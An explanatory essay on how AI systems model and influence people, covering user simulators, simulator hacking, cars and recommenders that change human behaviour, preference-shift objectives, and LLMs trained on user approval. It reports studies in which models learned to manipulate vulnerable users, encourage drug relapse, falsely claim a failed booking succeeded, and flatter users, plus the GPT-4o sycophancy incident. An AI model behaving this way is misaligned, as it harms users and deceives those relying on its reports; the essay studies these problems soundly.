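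Language models may also misrepresent how people make decisions. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with a large dataset of human choices between gambles. When simulating people or predicting their choices, the models followed expected value theory more closely than people do. For example, many people offered either $50 for certain or a 60% chance of $100 would take the $50, but the theory predicts that they would take the gamble because it is worth $60 on average.

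People also tend to assume that others are rational when explaining their behaviour. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to infer preferences from someone's choices, the answers correlated strongly with people's inferences. The models seem to have captured how people interpret behaviour better than how people behave. These models date from 2024, and choosing between gambles is very different from discussing a refund. But a simulated customer that acts too rationally would give an assistant too little practice with people who misjudge an offer, and an assistant that assumes users are rational could mistake a user's error for a preference.

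### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

Suh and colleagues tested this by changing only the simulator. They made two simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter language model. They prompted one to role-play a user with a particular goal, and fine-tuned the other on users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then trained two copies of a small assistant, one with each simulator, using the same algorithm and the same language models as judges. They gave the judges the user's goal and had them score each conversation as a whole.

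Next, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. On each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better reply. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people showed no clear preference for it. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with role-play. Both results are statistically significant.

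The role-play training had looked very successful by its own measure. The table shows the judges' average scores, out of 100, for each assistant when Suh and colleagues paired it with different simulated users.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with the fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted to WildChat | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
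| Fitted to a separate set of real conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The role-play assistant gained 20 points with the simulator it had trained with, 12 with the other two, and nothing measurable with people. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator did best in every row, even with the role-playing user it had not trained with. Suh and colleagues propose testing assistants with unfamiliar simulators as a practical substitute for testing them with people. These tests ranked the assistants in the right order, but they also showed a 12-point improvement that was not measurable with people. The participants only did writing tasks and the judges were language models, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

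More elaborate role-play helped somewhat. Suh and colleagues started each conversation with a real user's first message in one version, and gave the simulator personas, such as an impatient user, in another. They compared the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations, again with language models as judges. The assistant trained with plain role-play beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Real first messages raised this to 59.9% and personas to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the fitted simulator. Of the role-play versions, the study with people included only the plain one, so we don't know from it whether people would notice the fitted simulator's advantage over the persona version.

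A larger model improved the fitted simulator but not the role-playing one. With role-played personas, the original model gave a win rate of 61.3%. A newer model of the same size gave 60.0% and one with 32 billion parameters gave 63.3%, neither significantly different from the original. Fitted simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable role-player writes more fluently without becoming more typical of real users, while a larger fitted model gets better at predicting what real users write.

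WildBench probably favours the fitted simulator because its tasks also come from WildChat, although Suh and colleagues kept them out of the training data. Compared with plain role-play, training with the fitted simulator helped most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends mainly on finding a correct answer. The assistants had at most 3 billion parameters, and the training may help a much more capable assistant less if it already handles awkward users well.

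### Learning the simulator's habits

An assistant can also get better with its simulated user while getting worse with everyone else. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this user-simulator hacking in *LOGIGEN*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter agent on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer. The reward depended on whether the final database matched the correct one, so the agent could not earn it by pleasing the customer, but it could still learn phrasings that drew extra hints from this particular simulator.

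The study compared two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Temperature acts like 1/β in the formula for noisy rationality. If a model chooses one of two words 70% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, it chooses that word 99.98% of the time at 0.1. A simulated customer at 0.1 therefore gives almost the same reply whenever the agent says the same thing.

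The agent trained with the 0.1 customer earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested it with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Its success on retail tasks peaked around training steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, although it remained high with DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent trained with the 1.0 customer earned less reward, but its success with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

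This resembles the rise and fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. As in their experiments, the second measure came from a model rather than people. The curves also don't establish that the agent was extracting hints, since they would look much the same if it had become too specialised in one kind of customer.

Raising the temperature is an easy remedy, but it mainly varies what the simulator already tends to do. A simulated customer who always volunteers her order number may still volunteer it, but in more varied ways. Zeng and colleagues call raising the temperature an initial step and suggest adding different language models, varied personas and users who interrupt or make mistakes.

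Their experiment also suggests caution about *LOGIGEN*'s main result, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, while many of the competing models were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. However, the main training run used a temperature of 1.0, which held up better in the comparison. An assistant can also learn to manipulate a simulated user when the user's approval is the reward, whereas a database check does not reward manipulation.

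### Newer simulators, still without people

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and on people's own reports of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They also rewarded it for 13 awkward habits seen in real users, such as withholding the standard they will judge an answer by, gradually changing their requirements and failing to answer a clarifying question. On a benchmark that compares whole conversations with human ones, the simulator scored 94.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6.

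They then used it to train agents in multi-turn tasks. Across eight environments and nine simulated users that were new to the agents, those trained with MIMESIS scored 29.54 on average, while those trained the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user scored 26.10. The MIMESIS agents scored higher with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. The average rose to 31.09 with a further method, in which a coaching model reads the simulator's private reasoning and its next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gives more weight to the parts of the original reply that look better given that note.

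All nine test users were language models, so a gain of about 3 points across simulators is weak evidence of a gain with people. In the study by Suh and colleagues, an assistant gained 12 points with an unfamiliar simulator without becoming noticeably better for people. MIMESIS gives some reason for optimism because it learned from real conversations, as did the simulator that produced a measurable benefit in that study.

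Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds on τ-bench in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when frontier models play the customer, compared with 63.6% for real users. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% for a GPT-5.2 agent. If the real-user figure comes from their study, the comparison mixes two agents, and some of the difference may reflect improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

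Making simulated users more difficult is not enough to make the training useful. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced random sentences in a simulated customer's replies with a note that they were inaudible. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained on complete replies succeeded on 53.9% of retail tasks when replies were complete, but on only 41.2% when about 40% of the sentences were missing. An agent trained with missing sentences did no better on the incomplete replies, succeeding on 39.2% of tasks. Mixing complete and incomplete replies during training, or gradually removing more sentences, didn't improve results by more than the variation between runs.

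On a second benchmark, ToolWOZ, which covers restaurant, hotel and train bookings, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask for information five times as often after a gap, but their success hardly changed. Asking too few questions was therefore only part of the problem. Bao and colleagues found that agents often failed to recognise what was missing, and flagged as missing about half of the details they had already received.

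The proposed method, STAGPO, has the agent write down before each action what the task requires, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Ordinary training gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. STAGPO also compares turns from different conversations in which the agent wrote down the same situation, so it can credit a well-timed question separately from the rest of the conversation. On ToolWOZ with 40% of sentences missing, STAGPO raised a 2-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8% and a 4-billion-parameter agent's from 74.8% to 81.5%.

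The first of these gains is smaller than the 6.1-point spread that Bao and colleagues saw between three runs of a single configuration. The STAGPO agents also had a head start because they first learned from 33 example dialogues, and the agents in this comparison did not. The gaps were random, whereas a real customer leaves out what she thinks is obvious or doesn't know the agent needs. The simulated customer also had no indication that anything had gone missing, and the main experiments included no human customers.

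Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to check that the conclusions hold. This check still needs many participants if the improvement is small. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 people and 450 choices for each pair of assistants, and their margins of error were about four percentage points.

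## When does a plan that predicts people become a plan to change them?

An assistant that practises with simulated users learns how its replies affect what a user does next. A system that can predict how people will respond can also choose its actions to produce particular responses, and whether it does so depends on what it maximises.

Yudkowsky (2016) writes in *User maximization* that if the quantity an AI maximises includes a user response that the AI can affect, "you've just told the AI to optimize the user". His example is an AI that maximises the probability that the user's instructions are carried out. Because her instructions are a variable in the formula, the AI can raise this probability by getting her to give easier ones. It could not do this if her instructions were a constant.

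Suppose a canteen's ordering screen chooses a diner's lunch on two days to maximise the sum of her ratings out of 10. She rates salad 6 and pie 3, but one helping of pie leaves her with a lasting craving, after which she rates pie 10 and salad 2. Two salads earn 6 + 6 = 12 and two pies earn 3 + 10 = 13, so the screen chooses pie on both days. It makes no false claims, its model of her is exactly right, and nobody programmed it to change her tastes. If it had planned only one lunch at a time, it would have chosen salad on both days.

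### A car that makes room for itself

Planning around someone's response can also be quite ordinary. Autonomous cars traditionally predict where other drivers will go and stay out of their way, which makes them timid. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a car that takes into account how other drivers will react to it. It chooses its actions u by solving

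maximise over u: R(x, u, h(x, u))

R is the car's reward, x is the current situation and h(x, u) is the human driver's predicted response to the car's actions. The predicted response is part of what the car maximises, as in Yudkowsky's note.

Sadigh and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a driver's reward function, assuming that drivers are noisily rational. To predict the driver's response, the car then assumes she will do whatever is best for her given the car's plan. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) explains that this is a simplification, because it treats the driver as reacting to the car without trying to influence it in return. The car recalculates its plan at every step.

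The planner produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver because it predicted that she would brake. It blocked two lanes to make her move into a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. Results from a user study in which people drove the other car suggest that the planner could bring about the changes it planned.

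*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that also inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go through. It is rewarded partly for reducing its uncertainty about the driver, for example about whether she is paying attention, so it may nudge towards her lane and watch how she reacts.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners that account for other drivers' reactions are starting to make cars more aggressive, and proposes a formal account of courtesy for designers to build in. Another paper on such planners, *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), acknowledges that maximising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver's actions.

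### Influence and manipulation

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the definitions in use and found that they draw on four concepts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The table applies these to the merging car and the ordering screen.

| Concept | Merging car | Ordering screen |
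|---|---|---|
| Incentive: changing the person raises the system's reward | Yes, the car gets ahead sooner | Yes, it earns 13 points instead of 12 |
| Intent: the system plans for the effect | Yes, it calculates that she will brake | Yes, it plans both lunches together |
| Covertness: she is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Partly: she sees the car move in, but may not know that it is counting on her to brake | Yes, if she takes the pie for a guess at what she likes |
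| Harm: she is worse off than she would have been otherwise | Slightly, if she brakes safely | Before the craving she would say yes, and afterwards no |

Although incentive and intent don't distinguish the two cases, the car's behaviour is more acceptable because the driver can see most of what is happening and loses little. The car also changes only what she does for a few seconds, while the screen changes the tastes she uses to judge its choices.

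All four concepts are hard to apply. An incentive does not show that a system acts on it, since training may never find the strategy that would be rewarded. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which does not require a human-like mind. To check for intent, researchers may need access to predictions hidden inside a neural network. They could instead change how the system's actions affect people and see whether its behaviour adapts.

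*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that lawyers could attribute the designer's intention to the system or ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence, though it regards the question of AI intent as unresolved.

Covertness is difficult to measure because people may not know how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes. Covertness is also an imperfect sign of manipulation, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out. A guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is happening. To judge harm, we need to know how the person would have fared without the system. Comparing them with how they were at the start would count every change as harm, including what they learned from a good newspaper.

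### Preference shifts in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses posts, videos or products for its users, and its reward is usually some measure of engagement, such as clicks. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by learning more about its users, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. The term "auto-induced distributional shift" covers both attracting different users and changing the existing ones.

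A system's incentive to change its users is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Changing the training method can reveal it. Krueger and colleagues studied this with simple neural networks and population-based training, in which engineers train many copies of a system and keep the most successful. This selection can favour a copy whose users have become more predictable, even if each copy learns only to predict the next click.

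Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined systems that maximise engagement over a series of recommendations. They drew a causal diagram in which a recommendation can change a user's opinions, her opinions affect her later clicks, and those clicks determine the system's reward. If the system can get more reward by changing her opinions, it could learn to do so, which they call user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't change opinions.

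One experiment used five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system recommended 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The users were programmed to become more attached to their own side when they saw posts from the other.

The strongly left-wing user at first clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing her eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses the system 2.4 expected clicks. If this raised her rate for left-wing posts to 75%, the maximum in the simulation, 15 further left-wing posts would bring 5.25 extra clicks. The trained system learned a similar strategy. With the left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the series inferring their views and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, and then gained clicks from the polarisation. It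 used user tampering on everyone except the centrist.

Studies of real social media users inspired the polarisation rule, but Kasirzadeh and Evans greatly simplified it. They also chose a learning algorithm that provably converges on the best policy, because the deep-learning versions used in industry might have missed it. Their result shows that polarising people is the best strategy if people respond as the rule assumes, but not that any real platform's system has learned to do it.

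Evidence from real platforms is hard to get. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers need the owner's permission to monitor a deployed recommender, and owners rarely give it because the findings could damage their reputation.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a 2022 paper by Micah Carroll and others, proposes a remedy that compares how users' preferences change under a recommender with an estimate of how they would have changed without it. This avoids treating every change as harmful. But nobody can observe the same person with and without the recommender, so the comparison depends on another human model. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit the approach with progress, but say that researchers still need to understand how preferences shift naturally and how to tell those shifts from induced ones.

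### Which preferences should count?

Even a perfect model of how a person's preferences change would not settle which of them a system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by assuming that the system has such a model. Their formal setting adds a cognitive state, θ, to the usual state of the world, s. It includes everything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and a transition function

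T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a leads to the new world state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′. If no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the setting is normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which of her preferences count.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates them at −100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100. If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it converts him if its horizon is three steps or more. The original Bob would object, and the new Bob would want it to continue.

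Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column of the table shows what a system would choose at the canteen under each one, assuming that without the screen the diner would eat soup, which she rates 5 with or without the craving.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness | Canteen's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Rewards creating preferences that are easier to satisfy | Pie |
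| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed | Pie |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can prevent her from changing her mind | Salad |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on her natural course | Salad |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often leaves no option except doing nothing | Salad |
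| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Ignores later harm, and makes the system less capable | Salad |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often leaves no option except doing nothing | Soup |

Final reward gives the strongest incentive for influence. By the diner's final tastes, two pies are worth 20 points and two salads 12. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to standard RLHF, in which people judge a chatbot's reply after reading it, so a reply can earn approval by persuading them. They compare the real-time objective to recommenders trained with reinforcement learning. Both comparisons simplify how these systems work.

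Optimising for initial reward can lock people into the preferences they started with, even though it seems safer. If the canteen had first recorded the diner's tastes during a craving, it would try to keep her craving pie. Similarly, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging a client's unhealthy patterns of thought if it learned his preferences while he still endorsed those patterns.

A system can also lead people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

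ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (UD), which means that every reward function the person could come to have must rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one reward function without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version of her would welcome. But at the canteen, two salads are worth only 4 points to someone with the craving, compared with 10 for soup. Two pies are worth only 6 to someone without it, and one of each is worth 9. Every plan that departs from soup therefore fails, so using the screen is no better than leaving it off.

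People often want to be changed. Students use educational software to learn, and clients talk to a therapy chatbot hoping to think differently. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone may not be enough to distinguish such cases from manipulation. If the pie were a strong cheese that the diner disliked at first and then loved for the rest of her life, the numbers would be the same, but many people would be glad that someone had served it to her. A designer therefore has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate, or accept a system that does very little.

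### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to discourage influence is to shorten the system's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up reward. A system that looks only a few steps ahead can't learn a form of influence that takes longer, and it has less time to make up for any initial loss of reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a converse for a simple setting with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from the first to the second. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough, because the repeated gains eventually outweigh any initial loss.

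A short horizon also rules out useful influence that takes time, such as teaching a difficult concept, and it can encourage influence whose harms come later. Clickbait, for example, attracts a user now but reduces her trust in later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead will choose it every time, whereas one with a longer horizon can learn that it lowers total reward. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. No single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

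A different remedy changes how the system learns what people want. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that pursue a reward function while still learning it. They call the learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn.

In their experiments, a simulated robot in a small grid can ask its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money is worth 10 if the answer is banker, collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 if the answer is doctor, and each move costs 0.1. Until the robot asks, its learning rule assigns equal probability to the two careers. When both parents would say doctor, the trained robot avoids asking and goes straight for the money, for an expected reward of 4.9 under its rule (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move). Under the correct reward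 function, it earns −0.1, but it could have earned 0.9 by collecting the stethoscope.

An agent may still manipulate the process that sets its goal even if it can't shift the expected result. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this rule so that it wants the other side to win. Either way, it has a one-half chance of wanting white to win, so the process is not riggable. But the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

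Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment that its actions can't affect. They show how to use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward function someone will write down in an hour can interfere by writing the function itself. It gains nothing by interfering if its goal is the reward function that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on. The canteen's screen could similarly aim for what the diner would have liked if nobody had installed the screen.

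Making the learning process uninfluenceable takes away much of people's ability to correct the system. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to work out a great deal in advance. An uninfluenceable process also removes only the incentive to change what the system learns. The system that pushes a man into poetry still changes him, even though its reward function is fixed and taken from his initial ambition.

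Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that fixes of this kind carry over to recommenders. The fixes they examined work only if the hidden quantity the system is learning about does not affect what the system observes next. But a user's opinions affect her clicks, and a recommender that could not observe clicks would have nothing to learn from.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed path-specific objectives in 2022. These leave the link between opinions and clicks in place but give the system no credit for using it. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe it, designers first choose a delicate state, meaning the parts of a person that the system should have no incentive to change, such as her beliefs or moods. They then specify how this state would develop naturally, and the system plans as though its own actions had no effect on it. If the diner's taste is the delicate state, the screen scores two pies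 at 3 + 3 = 6 and serves salad.

Someone still has to decide what belongs in the delicate state and estimate its natural course. The method also removes the incentive to cause wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. If a designer treated a pupil's interests as part of the delicate state, a reading tutor would get no credit for teaching him to enjoy books. And a system that ignores its effect on people has no reason to cause a change in them or to avoid one. If the diner had rated the pie 7 to begin with, the screen would have served it and given her the craving anyway.

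## Do language models exploit what they learn about their users?

A chatbot can treat one user differently from another only if its network picks up something that distinguishes them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they used language models to generate roughly 13,900 conversations in which the user was, for example, a teenager or someone with little schooling.

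They then trained linear probes to estimate facts about the user, such as whether the user is over 64. A linear probe takes the network's internal values at one point in a conversation, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. On conversations outside the training set, the best probes identified the right category 94% to 98% of the time. Probes were generally more accurate in the network's later layers, which suggests that they used information the network had computed and not just the words in the conversation.

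A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal state while it was answering:

new state = old state + N × v

Here v is a direction associated with an attribute, such as high socioeconomic status, and N sets how far the state moves. For each attribute, the researchers asked 30 questions and generated two replies to each, with the state pushed in opposite directions. GPT-4 then matched the replies to the types of user with 93% to 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, the model had listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers pushed its state towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

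The directions that worked best for reading an attribute were less effective at changing the replies, succeeding 80% to 93% of the time. A developer with an accurate probe may therefore not have found the information that most affects what the model writes.

Nineteen people then used the chatbot alongside a dashboard that displayed the probes' estimates. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was representing him as a woman. The estimate of his gender was wrong, but it matched how the model was treating him. Three participants got more detailed answers after they set their gender to male. The sample was small and highly educated, and all these results come from one model that is now several generations old.

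The Hawaii reply stereotypes and misinforms the user, but the model gained nothing by it. A model exploits what it detects about people only if it uses that information to earn more reward.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training could produce this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, they trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones. The table shows the four settings.

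| Setting | What earned approval from the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs | Encourage the desire |
| Travel booking with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky first step, such as smoking | Taking the step and enjoying it, which raised her later ratings | Leave out the drawbacks so that she would go ahead |
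| Political questions | Agreement with her views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The booking assistant exploited the fact that the user couldn't see the tool fail. The model that gave advice about smoking earned its higher ratings by changing what the user did. Before this training, the model had behaved almost entirely acceptably, except in some of the advice conversations and in agreeing with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

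Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in their experiment "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target gameable users when the notes did not mention gullibility, so it could use other cues.

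Suppose that gameable users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of good advice. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that gives everyone good advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can get 100% by encouraging only the gameable users. Compared with giving everyone good advice, this raises approval among gameable users from zero to 100% without losing any from the others. Average approval rises by only two percentage points, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the change.

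These users were all language models following the researchers' instructions. Williams and colleagues considered an experiment with real people too costly and possibly unethical, since it would mean repeatedly deploying a model that might encourage someone's addiction. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues in which human evaluators came to accept wrong answers. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to exploit than outside evaluators, because a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator but can learn about the user from the conversation. However, Wen and colleagues did not test whether a model would single out vulnerable people.

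### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that showed the effect of approval on a much larger scale, although there was no evidence of targeting. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

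A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail about the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, not based on an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

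OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it. The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had added to the reward. If users approve of flattery, more flattery improves both the reward and the trial results.

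The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### Effects on people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models side with users and how this affects people. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

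On general requests for advice, models also endorsed people's actions 48% more than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. When a prompt described something harmful or dishonest, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed it 47% of the time. These percentages count only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the action. A typical model gave such a reply to 1,432 of the 6,560 prompts about harmful acts, so the 47% figure does not mean that models endorse nearly half of the harmful acts people describe.

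In three experiments, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States to receive replies that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour in a conflict. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among those who received affirming replies.

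| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real past conflict, discussed over eight turns | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still statistically significant when people discussed their own conflicts. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming replies.

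Participants nevertheless rated the quality of affirming replies 9% to 15% higher and were 13% more likely to want to use the adviser again. They often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that varied the label, replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Every participant received either affirmation or criticism, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from each. If the critical replies made people apologise more than they would have without any advice, the sycophantic replies may have done less damage than the measured difference suggests. The researchers also measured intentions right after one reply or conversation. Wanting to use an adviser again is only weak evidence of dependence,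 and establishing dependence would require observing the same people repeatedly.

### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm to users' judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, language models classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones.

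The study distinguishes conversations that could weaken someone's judgement from those that showed signs of this having happened. The most severe cases of what it calls reality distortion potential, in which Claude confirmed a delusional belief or provided fabricated information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let the chatbot make moral judgements for them. Action distortion potential arises when they let it make personal decisions or write messages that express their feelings or values. Severe cases of each made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

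Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million), users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. In another 0.018% (about 270), users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had written, and later showed signs of regret. A typical comment was "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no signs that users had made moral judgements at odds with their own values.

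These rates probably miss some cases, because a user who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But classification errors could also make the rates too high. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 as showing an adopted false belief, that would account for about a fifth of the reported cases. In validation, more than 95% of the classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how many people would have held the same beliefs without Claude.

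About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Claude rarely invented a false belief. More often, the user asked Claude to confirm one, Claude did, and the user added to the belief and asked again. Users who treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it were more likely to show signs of actual harm.

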